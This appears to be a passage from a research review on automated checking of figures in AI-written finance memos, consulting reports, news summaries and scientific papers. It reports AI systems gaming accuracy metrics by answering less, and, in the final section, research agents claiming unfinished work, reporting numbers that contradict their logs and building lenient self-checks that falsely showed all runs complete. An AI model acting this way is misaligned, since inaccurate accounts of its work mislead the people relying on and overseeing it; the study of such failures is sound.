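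There is little evidence on whether such definitions suit readers. For example, the researchers didn't test this for Solatorio's rule for "about" or Evergreen's threshold for "common". A range such as "between 10% and 13%" needs no definition, and a program can easily test it. A language-model judge may have more trouble, since Gemini 2.5 Flash often rejected correct ranges in the NumPert tests.

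Once a list of required figures exists, reporting coverage beside accuracy takes almost no extra work. Report A would then show "90% correct, 20 of 20 figures stated" and Report B "100% correct, 4 of 20 figures stated". Sadi and colleagues recommend reporting both, because a model can get a low error rate by declining to answer hard questions. In the results from Wang and colleagues, the accuracy scores alone look like a pure improvement, and only the number of claims shows how much the answers had shrunk.

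These studies used coverage to describe models' behavior but didn't test whether publishing it discourages gaming. Publishing coverage would not stop a model from adding irrelevant facts, as in the answer about Leon Wildes, unless coverage counted only the facts the reader needed.

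## What has checking found in finance and consulting?

Nearly all the evidence on checkers in finance comes from benchmarks, including the VeriFin and NumTrace results in earlier sections. The exception is one small pilot at a financial firm. None of the studies below measured how many wrong figures a checker kept out of documents that people later used.

In consulting, outsiders have found many errors in firms' published reports. Most of these errors were invented sources or case studies, which recalculating a number would not reveal.

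### Six types of claim

The pilot tested FinGround, a system that answers questions about company filings, checks each claim in the answer and rewrites the unsupported ones. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) also reports benchmark results. Wu works for Stellaris AI, which supported the research together with the University of Hong Kong.

FinGround sorts claims into six types and checks each type differently. The last column gives its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, for finding wrong claims.

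| Type | Example of a wrong claim | Check | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Revenue was $42.3 billion (correct: $38.7 billion) | Look up the table cell | 88.1% |
| Temporal | Revenue fell in the third quarter (correct: the second) | Compare the periods | 92.3% |
| Entity and attribute | Jane Smith is chief financial officer (correct: chief operating officer) | Match the name and role | 95.6% |
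| Comparative | Revenue grew 15% (correct: 8%) | Redo the arithmetic | 89.7% |
| Regulatory | A made-up reference to a rule | Look up the rule | 91.8% |
| Computational | Gross margin was 62.4% (correct: 58.1%) | Reconstruct the formula and recalculate | 90.2% |

For a computational claim, FinGround picks the formula that the claim implies from a library of 47 templates, takes the inputs from table cells and recalculates the result. For gross margin, the formula is

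(revenue − cost of sales) / revenue

FinGround accepts a difference of up to 0.5% to allow for rounding. In the first section's example, the memo rounded revenue growth of 11.6% to 12%. FinGround would reject the 12% if the limit is 0.5% of the calculated value, which allows only figures from 11.56% to 11.67%, but would accept it if the limit is half a percentage point.

A small language model trained on labels from GPT-4o splits the answers into claims and decides most of the verdicts, so fixed code does only part of the checking.

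Guo and colleagues tested FinGround on 1,200 answers written by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, in which three finance experts had labelled the claims. Computational claims were wrong most often, 28.4% of the time. FinGround flagged 90.2% of all the wrong claims, and 92.7% of the claims it flagged were wrong.

Hedged language caused 52% of the false alarms. A declared tolerance for "approximately" or "roughly" could prevent some of these, but not those caused by "may" and "could potentially", which are common in companies' descriptions of their risks. Another 31% involved figures that a company had later restated, so the evidence contained both the old and new values.

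FinGround was weakest at detecting small numerical errors. When Guo and colleagues tested it on 50 claims whose values were wrong but within 5% of the correct ones, it caught only 71.4%. Fixed numerical limits caught 89% of such errors but raised the false alarm rate by 8.3 percentage points. Guo and colleagues recommend that people check every number when a small error could have serious consequences.

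### Results with the same evidence

Better search alone can reduce the number of unsupported claims a system makes. To control for this, Guo and colleagues also gave FinGround's search results to the competing systems. The table shows results on FinQA, a set of questions about company earnings reports. A claim counts as unsupported if the evidence contradicts it or there is no relevant evidence.

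| System | Unsupported claims, own search | Unsupported claims, FinGround's search | Accuracy of answers, FinGround's search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with written reasoning | 18.6% | 11.3% | 75.8% |
| Self-RAG | 22.1% | 13.7% | 73.5% |
| FinGround | 3.6% | 3.6% | 75.1% |

With the same evidence, FinGround's rate of unsupported claims was 68% lower than GPT-4o's, since (11.3 − 3.6) / 11.3 ≈ 0.68. But it didn't answer more questions correctly, with an accuracy of 75.1% against GPT-4o's 75.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

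A system can also lower its rate of unsupported claims by saying less, as described in the previous section. When FinGround deleted unsupported claims instead of rewriting them, the rate stayed at 3.6% but accuracy fell to 70.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the gap between FinGround and a current model may be smaller.

### Four weeks at a financial firm

In the pilot, 24 analysts in equity research and compliance at one firm used FinGround for four weeks. The pilot covered 1,847 queries about 43 filings and had no control group.

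Guo and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 6.1% and a miss rate of 3.8%. The second figure comes from 27 errors that analysts noticed and FinGround had missed. It can't be a share of the queries, because 27 / 1,847 is only about 1.5%. Working backwards gives

27 / 0.038 ≈ 710

If the miss rate is, as usual, the share of real errors that FinGround missed, then there were about 710 errors and it caught about 680. Guo and colleagues report neither number, so this is a guess at what they divided by.

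The true miss rate was probably higher than 3.8%, because the count left out errors that both FinGround and the analyst overlooked. FinGround missed 9.8% of the errors on the benchmark, where experts had labelled the claims in advance. In the pilot, 56% of the known misses were computational claims whose inputs the search had not found. Guo and colleagues consider these the hardest errors for people to catch, so analysts may well have missed others like them.

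Of the 24 analysts, 20 rated the system's practical acceptability at four or five out of five. They strongly preferred citations that pointed to an exact table cell, which let them check a claim in seconds rather than minutes. They most valued explanations that put conflicting figures side by side, such as $4.2 billion in the source and $4.8 billion in the answer.

The pilot had no control group, so it can't show whether FinGround made the analysts' work more accurate. Guo and colleagues describe the results as "qualitative design signals". They also worry that analysts who come to trust the system will do less checking themselves, letting the errors it misses spread further. They designed FinGround with the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems in mind, but stress that it doesn't certify compliance and that liability for AI-checked claims is unresolved.

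### Small error rates in long memos

An analyst's memo contains many more claims than the answer to a single question. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents each write a memo on 30 companies for each of 12 quarters, for a total of 1,440 memos. The agents received official documents for the quarter, such as the SEC filing and the earnings release. Each memo had to contain 900 to 1,200 words plus a table of key figures.

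Software extracted 77,272 claims from the memos and used rules to check them against the same documents. Before comparing values, it tried to match the company, period, metric, accounting basis, scope and unit. Every row of the table except the last gives results as percentages of each agent's claims.

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5.5) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
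| Verified | 47.4 | 37.3 | 45.8 | 44.0 |
| Partially verified | 26.6 | 42.5 | 35.5 | 37.4 |
| Not applicable | 19.1 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| Unverified | 5.2 | 10.6 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Refuted | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Share of memos with a refuted claim | 36.9 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 41.1 |

The checker refuted fewer than 2% of the claims, but about four in ten memos contained at least one of them. If each of n claims independently has a probability p of being refuted, the chance that a memo contains at least one is

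1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Claude's memos averaged 50 claims, and 1.28% of all their claims were refuted, so the formula puts the share of memos with at least one refuted claim at about 47%. The actual share was 41%. Codex's memos averaged 63 claims, with 1.77% refuted, so the formula gives about 68%, but the actual share was 37%. Codex's errors were concentrated in fewer memos. Codex memos with any refuted claims had three on average, and 25 had six or more.

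Wrong values made up 73% of the refuted claims, and wrong growth calculations another 15%. In almost all the rest, Codex said a company had not disclosed a figure when it had. A checker that looks only at the digits in a memo would miss these errors, because "not disclosed" contains no digits.

### What the memo checker left undecided

"Not applicable" covers opinions and disclaimers, such as describing the view of a company as "constructive". Luo and colleagues never count these as errors but include them in the total number of claims, which lowers the error rate. For Codex, the rate is 402 / 22,757 ≈ 1.8%. Leaving out its 4,350 opinions and disclaimers raises it to 402 / 18,407 ≈ 2.2%. The other agents' rates change less because their memos contained fewer such statements.

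The large "partially verified" group matters more. For these claims, the checker confirmed the main point but not every figure or detail. It fully verified or refuted only 45% of all claims, and refuted 3.0% of those.

To test the checker, Luo and colleagues reviewed by hand 200 claims it had refuted and agreed with 188 of the verdicts. They also sampled 500 claims it had verified, but the paper has blank placeholders where the results should be, so no published estimate exists of how many wrong claims the checker verified.

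The paper's own example suggests that errors did get through. A Codex memo on Home Depot's fourth quarter puts total sales at $39.7 billion. In the same section, it gives sales of building materials, decor and hardlines as

52.8 + 51.8 + 48.6 = 153.2 billion dollars

Three parts of the business can't have sold almost four times as much as the whole company, so their figures are almost certainly for the full year. The checker labelled all three claims "partially verified" because it had found one of the two numbers in each. Adding up the parts and comparing the sum with the company total would have exposed the problem.

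The memo then states that "no listed driver declined", directly after reporting a 0.3% fall in decor sales. The checker labelled this claim "partially verified" too. It also gave two verdicts on the figure of $556.90 for sales per square foot, refuting it in the text but partially verifying it in the table. A rule that gives the same verdict for the same input can evidently give different verdicts when the same fact is worded differently.

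The rules did not cover some errors. An investment practitioner who read individual memos closely found claims about events after the quarter had ended. No document for that quarter could contradict these claims, so the checker would probably label them unverified, and they would not count towards the refuted rate.

Luo and colleagues also checked the memos against the same documents that the agents had used, so an error in those documents would go undetected. *FinVeriQA* (2026) describes a test in which several agents shared one wrong number. Checking against the shared evidence caught 35% of the resulting errors, compared with 77% for checking against an independent source. With a reasoning model, the rates were 68% and 90%. The test was designed to find the largest likely benefit of using an independent source, and official filings are probably more reliable than the test's deliberately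 corrupted evidence.

### Tools with few published results

*ProvenanceTrace*, by Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) of the AI company Domyn, describes a system with a separate route for numbers. It puts them into a standard format and checks that the value, unit and scale agree with the evidence. Claims that fail go to a language model for a final verdict.

One checker was tested on an eight-agent system that gives investment advice, with each of 420 prompts run twice. It classed 87.4% of 23,093 claims as supported. On general questions checked against Wikipedia, the figure was 69.6%.

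The 87.4% is weak evidence that the advice was accurate. The evidence for a claim could include the agents' own logs and generated text, so an agent's earlier mistake could count as support for its later claim. Domyn's own language model assigned the support labels, and nobody compared them with human judgements. Saxena and colleagues present the work as an early demonstration and don't report separate results for the numeric route, which would have shown how much the fixed checks contributed.

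An open project connected with FinGPT, a family of financial language models, already offers users a check against XBRL filings. As Agentic FinSearch's *XBRL Validation Pipeline* explains, the user asks a question and then clicks a "Validate" button below the answer. Each claim gets one of four verdicts:

- Verified: the number matches the filing.
- Mismatch: the number differs by more than the tolerance.
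- Skipped: the checker can't settle the claim, for example because it doesn't have the filing.
- Not applicable: the measure doesn't exist for that company. Many banks, for example, don't report current assets separately, so they have no current ratio.

The tolerance for an expected value E is the larger of 0.0001 × |E| and 0.005. For total assets of $350 billion, this allows a difference of $35 million. For a gross margin of 0.44, it allows a difference of 0.005, or half a percentage point.

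So far, the tool covers only one filing each from Apple, Microsoft and Tesla, all for fiscal 2023, and tests three relationships: the balance sheet identity, gross margin and the current ratio. The usual balance sheet formula, assets = liabilities + equity, is off by 0.2% for Tesla because it leaves out certain outside investors' stakes in Tesla's subsidiaries, so the developers added a term for them.

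The checks themselves use no language model, but they test only claims that the answering agent reports to the tool, so any wrong figure the agent doesn't report goes untested.

Agentic FinSearch gives no figures for how many people use the button or how often its verdicts are right. The target is to cover at least 80% of claims on a set of 24 questions once the tool has more filings. A claim counts as covered if the process produces "any verdict", and one of the four verdicts is "Skipped". If skipped claims count, the tool could reach its target without settling most of the claims.

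### Consulting reports that outsiders checked

Deloitte refunded part of its fee for a report it wrote for the Australian government in 2025. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes an invented quotation from a court judgment and references to papers that don't exist. In the revised version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model.

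A second Deloitte report, for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, cited invented papers to support its cost-effectiveness analyses. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and that correcting them would not change the findings.

Several later cases came from GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI-written text and checking citations. It therefore has a commercial interest in finding such errors. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* is a series of investigations into the large consulting firms.

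- **EY Canada:** The firm recalled a report on fraud in loyalty programs in May 2026, according to AB Magazine's *AI content review is crucial*. Raconteur's *AI hallucinations pose serious questions for professional services* puts the number of citations to nonexistent sources at 16 out of 27.
- **KPMG:** GPTZero judged only five of 45 citations in a report on AI agents to be accurate. Most of the others had wrong titles or other details, and 12 were too vague to trace. Four organisations named in the report, including UBS and Transport for London, told the Financial Times that KPMG had described their use of AI wrongly, according to Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report*.
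- **PwC Middle East:** GPTZero found invented sources and unsupported claims in four reports. One described four governments as users of a PwC product called Citizen Pulse, but none of the cited sources mentioned it. The Financial Times verified the findings, according to Constantin (2026), in *PwC is the latest Big Four firm caught publishing AI slop*.
- **Accenture:** Cawley (2026), in *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations*, reported in November on a paper with as many as 15 allegedly fictitious citations and case studies.

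A number checker would have done little about most of these errors. It can't look up a figure in a paper that doesn't exist, so the best it can do is abstain and give the reason. It would skip a case study with no figures. KPMG's report, for instance, described a Japanese railway's use of AI agents and apparently cited a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI, an error that someone had to read the source to find.

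### The errors that were numbers

GPTZero's investigations also turned up some numerical errors, which the table compares with what a checker could have done.

| Report | Claim | Problem | Could a checker catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY Canada | Unused loyalty points are worth $200 billion | Elsewhere, $200 billion is the value of all points | Yes, by comparing the two claims |
| EY Canada | Fraud attacks have risen 89% since 2019 | A later page limits the rise to 2018–2019 | Yes, if it checks the period |
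| PwC Middle East | China has 13 million public charging points for electric cars | The cited source gives 3.58 million | Yes, by lookup |
| PwC Middle East | A percentage from a PwC survey of chief executives | The cited article doesn't mention the survey | It could report missing support, but not that the number is wrong |
| KPMG | 55% of chief executives rank AI as their top investment priority | A KPMG survey from the same month gives 71% | Only if that survey is the right source |

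The clearest case is the $200 billion. EY's report also stated that 30 to 50% of points go unused. If the unused points alone were worth $200 billion, all points together would be worth at least

200 / 0.5 = 400 billion dollars

so both uses of the figure can't be right. Strictly, this is a test of internal consistency rather than recomputation, so it exposes the contradiction but can't show which figure is correct.

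Whether a checker accepts the claim of 13 million charging points can depend on which sources it searches. The cited report, from the International Energy Agency, gives 3.58 million, so a checker that looked only there would reject the claim. One that searched more widely might accept it, because 13 million appears in the agency's later data as the number of electric cars sold in China since 2010. GPTZero suspects that an AI tool confused the cars with the charging points.

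The last two rows need more caution. GPTZero gives PwC's survey figure as 73%, while Constantin gives what appears to be the same figure as 70%. Either number could be a correct result with the wrong footnote. GPTZero also acknowledges that KPMG's 55% may have an innocent explanation. KPMG's report cited only "KPMG research", which could mean another survey or a differently worded question. A careful checker would abstain until someone identified the survey.

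These cases don't show how common wrong numbers are in consulting reports. GPTZero found them with an automated search for suspicious citations, which would have been less likely to flag reports with sound citations and wrong figures. The outside checks also came after publication, when some of the claims had already spread. For example, a Canberra Times article that referred to EY's report had appeared in more than 60 newspapers across Australia.

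## What has checking found in journalism?

Newsrooms can check the numbers in politicians' claims, in their own reporters' data stories, and in text written by language models. Most measured results concern the first two, and some of the tools are older than ChatGPT. For AI-written news, the public record consists mainly of corrections.

The older work still shows how well the method works, because a program compares a sentence with a table in the same way whether a person or a model wrote the sentence. The error rates apply less well to language models, because reporters mistype and miscount, while models more often misattribute numbers.

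### Reporters' data stories

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) describes AggChecker, which works like a spell checker for numbers. It turns each numeric claim into likely database queries, runs them, and highlights the claims that seem wrong.

One of their test articles, from the website FiveThirtyEight, counted the lifetime bans in American football, including one for gambling. The words "lifetime ban" don't appear in the data, which list the length of such a ban as "indef". AggChecker therefore considers many possible queries and estimates how likely each one is to be what the writer meant:

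probability ∝ prior × keyword match × result match

- The prior is higher for queries like those behind the article's other claims. In this article, 11 of the 13 claims depended on the length of the suspension.
- The keyword match measures how well the query fits the words around the number.
- The result match is 0.999 if the query's result rounds to the claimed number, and 0.001 if it doesn't.

AggChecker chose a query that counted only indefinite gambling suspensions because it returned 1, as the article claimed. A query that counted every gambling suspension had looked more likely at first, but it returned 5.

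Using the claimed number to choose the query can cause AggChecker to miss wrong claims. It tries tens of thousands of queries for a typical article, and one of them may return the same wrong number by coincidence. With keywords alone, it caught 93.8% of the wrong claims, but only 13.3% of the claims it flagged were wrong. With all three factors, it caught 70.8% of the wrong claims (34 of 48), and 36.2% of its flags were right, with 60 false alarms.

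The test set contained 392 claims from 53 articles, including pieces from the New York Times, Vox and Wikipedia. Jo and colleagues worked out the correct query for each claim by hand. They found that 12% of the claims were wrong and that 17 of the articles contained at least one error. The authors of some articles confirmed the mistakes:

| Claim | Correct value | Author's explanation |
|---|---|---|
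| Three lifetime bans were for repeated substance abuse | 4 | The data changed after publication |
| Two politicians had given money to 64 candidates | 63 | None, but the author agreed |
| 13% of programmers were entirely self-taught | 14% | A rounding error or typo |

The claim about the bans was apparently correct when the article came out. A checker that uses the latest data can therefore reject a claim that was true when someone wrote it, unless the provenance record includes the version of the data.

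Because the automatic verdicts were unreliable, Jo and colleagues intended people to review them. In a user study, eight people, seven of them computer science majors, checked six articles, using AggChecker for some and writing their own database queries for others. They verified claims six times faster with AggChecker. They also found all the wrong claims with it, compared with 30% with their own queries, but the articles contained only three wrong claims.

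Untrained crowd workers did less well. When they checked a whole article, they found 56% of the errors with AggChecker and none with a spreadsheet, though only 19 people completed the task with AggChecker and 13 with a spreadsheet. When they checked just two sentences, they found 86% of the errors with AggChecker and 42% with a spreadsheet.

A newsroom could use the same approach on AI-written data stories, and a current language model would probably choose the right query more often than AggChecker did with keywords. But the 12% error rate is for human writers and doesn't show how often a model would be wrong.

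### Politicians' numbers at Radio France

Fact-checkers at FranceInfo, part of the public broadcaster Radio France, helped computer scientists at the research institute Inria build a tool for checking politicians' statistics. *Fact-checking Multidimensional Statistic Claims in French* (Balalau, Ebel and colleagues, 2022) calls the tool StatCheck. It is unrelated to statcheck, the tool psychologists use.

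StatCheck monitors the Twitter and Facebook accounts that journalists choose. By default, it looks for sentences that contain a statistical topic, a number with a unit, and a date. If the text gives no date, it uses the date of the post. It skips sentences in the future tense or the first person, which are often promises, although journalists can turn this filter off.

StatCheck then searches tables from INSEE, the French statistics office, and Eurostat, its EU counterpart. The Eurostat files alone contain about 415 million lines. The search has to handle differences in wording and geography. For example, the figures relevant to a claim about "pupils in Île-de-France" may be listed under "students" in Paris and Essonne, two of the region's departments. StatCheck returns the most relevant cells with a link to the original publication.

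The system doesn't label claims true or false. The journalists wanted to decide that themselves, because they are professionally responsible for any verdict they publish. Balalau and colleagues also point out that a 5% difference between a claim and the official figure may be negligible in one context and a serious attempt to mislead in another, so a fixed tolerance can't distinguish the two cases.

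The researchers took 1,595 random tweets from the accounts they followed and found 59 with a verifiable numeric claim. Even INSEE's extensive data was enough to check only 16 of them (27%). StatCheck's default method detected 12 of those 16, but two-thirds of the tweets it picked out could not be checked against INSEE's data.

A separate language model selects sentences worth checking, whether or not StatCheck has the data to check them. The journalists had chosen to fact-check 29 of the 1,954 sentences in the 2022 French presidential debate. The model selected 443, including 27 of those 29. A journalist using the model's selection would have 77% fewer sentences to read, but would still read about 16 for each one the journalists had chosen. The test measured only the selection of sentences, and someone still had to check the numbers.

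In 2022, Balalau and colleagues reported that the FranceInfo team used StatCheck every day, but didn't report how much time the tool saved or how many false claims it helped the team find. *From data to journalism* (Barret, 2024) still listed the team as a partner in January 2024.

*Scrutinizer* (Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues, 2020) describes another tool that leaves the decision to people. The tool suggests database queries to teams of fact-checkers and improves its suggestions as they verify more claims.

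### Claims with no obvious table

AggChecker starts with the right database and StatCheck with a fixed collection of statistics, but fact-checkers often have neither. *QuanTemp* (Venktesh and Anand, 2024) introduced a dataset of real numeric claims that fact-checking organisations had already examined. The dataset became the basis of a task in CheckThat! 2025, a competition for researchers. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (Venktesh, Setty and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

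Each claim came with 100 passages that a keyword search had found in a collection of web pages. The organisers had excluded fact-checking websites so that systems couldn't simply copy the answer. Each system had to choose one of three labels, which *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) defines as follows:

- True: the evidence fully supports the claim.
- False: the evidence clearly refutes it.
- Conflicting: the evidence is ambiguous, contradictory or supports only part of the claim.

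The score was macro-F1, which is the F1 score for each label, averaged over the labels. It prevents a system from doing well by always choosing the commonest one. Of the 3,656 English test claims, 2,275 were false, so a system that called everything false would be right 62% of the time. But its macro-F1 would be only

(0 + 0.767 + 0) / 3 ≈ 25.6%

The lowest-ranked English system scored 25.57%, so it may have done exactly this.

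| Language | Labels | Test claims | Best macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3 | 3,656 | 59.54% |
| Spanish | 3 | 1,806 | 50.34% |
| Arabic | 2 | 482 | 96.15% |

The team LIS came first in all three languages. The Arabic task was much easier, partly because it had no "conflicting" label. In English, LIS was the only one of ten teams to beat the best earlier result, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The teams mostly used small models or older ones such as GPT-4o mini, so the scores don't show what the best models of late 2026 can do.

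One claim in the dataset is that US discretionary spending rose by "20-some percent" in two years without the stimulus and by more than 80% with it. To check this, a system must find spending figures for the right years, decide what belongs to the stimulus, and calculate two growth rates. If only one of the claimed rates is right, the correct label may be "conflicting".

Other claims involve little or no calculation. About 27% of the English claims are about time, such as the claim that a 1974 film inspired the title of an Aerosmith song. A claim can also exaggerate what a number means. Venktesh and colleagues mention a social media post claiming that a US health agency had "quietly" deleted 6,000 vaccine deaths from its website, when the agency had made a clerical correction.

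*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) describes a new version of the task that also evaluates the reasoning behind each verdict. This matters because a system can output the right label for the wrong reason.

These results are a poor guide to checking AI-written news. Fact-checkers chose the claims as worth investigating, and most are false. An editor checking an AI summary also has a much easier search, because the source is usually the article being summarised.

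### Templates and AI summaries

News organisations were automating simple stories, such as company earnings reports, long before they had chatbots. A template might read "Revenue rose [growth] to [revenue]", and code would calculate the growth, fill in both numbers and change "rose" to "fell" if revenue had fallen. Each slot accepts only one kind of figure, so the binding is fixed in advance. Claim-locked reporting, described earlier, extends this idea to more complex reports.

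A template can still produce a false story if the data are wrong or its author overlooked a special case. Suppose a company splits each share into seven, and the price goes from $700 to $100. Shareholders have lost nothing, but a template that compares the two prices will report a fall of 86%. A checker that uses the same prices and formula will approve that figure. The error will recur with every share split, but one correction to the code will fix all future stories.

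In an AI summary, the model determines which facts appear and how they are phrased, so a mistake in one summary may not recur in the next. Bloomberg started putting three AI-written bullet points at the top of articles in January 2025. *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries* (Roush, 2025) quotes a late-March New York Times report that Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen of that year's summaries. One gave the wrong date for a round of US tariffs, another dated President Trump's tariffs on Canada to 2024, and others contained incorrect figures.

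Bloomberg responded that 99% of its summaries met its editorial standards and that journalists had full control over them, according to The Washington Times (2025). If the three dozen corrected summaries were the other 1%, Bloomberg would have published about 3,600 summaries in total. But a count of corrections excludes any errors that nobody noticed.

Comparing every date and figure in a summary with the article should catch a year that the article never mentions, but it might miss a date that the article gives for a different tariff. It also wouldn't catch errors that don't involve numbers. For example, Bloomberg withdrew one summary that wrongly said the United Steelworkers union opposed a steel mill owner's plans.

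### Human review in newsrooms

Reporters at the US newspaper group McClatchy have to check AI-written copy against their own reporting materials. Columbia Journalism Review describes this as a new layer of work, looking for mistakes they would never have made themselves. In one case they missed an error, and McClatchy later removed the line without publishing a correction, apparently against its own policy. A McClatchy executive said the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and an editor had changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. Counts of published corrections can understate the number of errors because they leave out silent changes like this one.

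*The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* (Arana, 2026) describes a trial of AI-written news summaries of about 150 words. An error got through despite The Daily Beast's safeguards.

Many of the best-known AI failures in journalism don't involve numbers, so a number checker would not have caught them. Tobitt (2026) keeps a list of failures, *AI in journalism*, for the trade publication Press Gazette. The cases she highlights include a column by a fake author in the Mississippi Free Press and a New York Times article that presented an AI summary of a Canadian politician's views as a direct quotation.

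None of these accounts gives error rates before and after a newsroom started checking the figures in its AI-written text. They show that errors get past human reviewers, but not how many of those errors a checker would have prevented.

### How AI assistants report the news

Readers also get news from AI assistants, with no editor in between. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), published by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, is a joint study by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 common news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

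They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31% of answers, while 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. The rate of accuracy problems was similar across the four assistants, between 18% and 22%. The accuracy rating covered names, numbers, dates, quotations and descriptions of events together, so the share of answers with a wrong number is unknown.

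The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. Between the two tests, the share of answers to the BBC's questions with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% (of 362 answers) to 25% (of 237). With samples of this size, the drop could be due to chance. The assistants have also changed a great deal since mid-2025.

Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, but in 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The number of host countries was fixed, whereas the death toll had risen over time, and articles from different days gave different figures. To catch an outdated toll, a checker would need to record the date of each count and look for a later one.

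## What has checking found in science?

Published science contained many wrong numbers before AI agents began writing papers. Automated checks of psychology journals found at least one inconsistent statistic in about half of the articles they could process. Those checks could use only the printed article, while a checker of AI-written papers can often search the agent's files too.

### Errors in human-written papers

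Many psychology papers report p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as "significant". Papers usually print the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) beside the p-value, so a program can recalculate it from these without the data.

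Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, describe how their tool statcheck does this:

1. It converts an article to plain text.
2. It searches for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association, such as "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05".
3. It recalculates the p-value from the test statistic and the degrees of freedom.
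4. It flags an inconsistency if the two p-values disagree, and a "gross inconsistency" if the disagreement changes whether the result is significant.

In the example, a t of exactly 2.0 gives p = 0.055, which contradicts "p < .05". But a t that rounds to 2.0 can be anything from 1.95 to 2.05, which puts p between 0.0498 and 0.0613. Part of that range is below 0.05, so statcheck accepts the result.

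Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 articles from eight journals and found checkable results in 16,695 of them. Of these articles, 49.6% had at least one inconsistency and 12.9% had a gross one. The rates for individual p-values were much lower, at 9.7% and 1.4%, but a typical article contained about 11 of them. Gross inconsistencies were somewhat more common among results reported as significant (1.56%) than among the others (0.97%), perhaps because researchers are less inclined to double-check a result they hoped for.

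When statcheck flags a p-value, the error may be in another number. For example, if someone types F = 1.203 instead of 12.03, statcheck flags the p-value even though it is correct.

GRIM, a test that Brown and Heathers published in 2017, flags means that are impossible for the sample size, as Alfaqeeh and colleagues explain. Suppose a paper reports that 28 people gave an average rating of 3.47 on a scale of whole numbers. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 3.47 × 28 = 97.16. The nearest possible totals give

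97 / 28 ≈ 3.46 and 98 / 28 = 3.50

so no set of 28 ratings has a mean of 3.47. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, and a mean with random decimals would fail the test 72% of the time. With 100 people or more, every two-decimal mean is possible and the test can't catch anything.

### Are statcheck's flags reliable?

statcheck also flags some correct results. It can mistake a one-sided test for a two-sided one, and it doesn't recognise corrections for multiple testing, which deliberately raise the p-values when a study runs many tests. Nuijten and colleagues argue that such corrections are too rare to matter, because only 96 of their 30,717 articles contain the word "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction.

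In its own validation, on 49 articles that other researchers had already checked by hand, statcheck flagged 56 results. Eleven of these, about a fifth, were false alarms because the results were correct once the correction for multiple testing was taken into account. Another 11 were reported as "p = .000", which the human checkers had accepted but statcheck counts as an error because a p-value can't be exactly zero. The rates of gross inconsistencies were similar, at 1.0% of results for statcheck and 0.9% for the human checkers.

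One of statcheck's developers compares it to a spellchecker in LSE's *statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (2018). She finds her spellchecker useful even though it flags some correct words, such as her first name. The comparison works only if authors can overrule a flag. The publisher PsychOpen asks authors to correct any inconsistencies before their articles appear.

Using statcheck in peer review seems to reduce inconsistencies in published articles. In *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline*, Nuijten and Wicherts (2024) compared two journals that used it with two similar journals that didn't, across more than 7,000 articles. Inconsistencies fell considerably faster in the journals that used it. But these journals chose to adopt the tool, so other reforms there may explain part of the difference, and Nuijten and Wicherts call their evidence "preliminary".

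A consistency test can't catch a number that someone miscopied before calculating with it. *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results* describes the 2015 study as covering 39,717 articles, of which 16,695, or 42%, had checkable results. The division is correct, but the study covered 30,717 articles, so the share should be 54%. Finding this mistake requires comparing the number with the original paper.

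### Papers by AI agents

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents 15 open research problems each, mostly from scientists at US Department of Energy laboratories. For each problem, an author of an existing paper proposed a follow-up study that nobody had published. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a full list of requirements. They had no time limit, and each had to submit a paper with its code and logs.

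GPT-6 Astra graded the 135 submissions, four times each. The grading included an integrity gate, with criteria such as whether the numbers match the logs and whether the paper describes what the code does. Only 21 submissions met every criterion:

- GPT-6 Astra passed with 11 of its 15 papers.
- GPT-5.6 Sol passed with six.
- Claude Opus 5.5 passed with four.
- The other six agents never passed.

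No submission met the scientists' full standard for a successful study.

Of the 114 submissions that failed, 90 had a mismatch between the paper and the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. A submission fails if it misses even one criterion. If meeting 90% of the criteria were enough, 31 submissions would have passed instead of 21.

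Some agents relied on faulty checks of their own work. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It built a completion checker from that program's list of runs instead of the original plan, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found overly lenient checks in 58.

Their own paper contains outdated figures. One passage names GPT-5.6 Sol as the only agent with submissions that passed the integrity gate, and a caption refers to 105 submissions instead of 135. Both apparently describe an earlier version of the study, which had seven agents.

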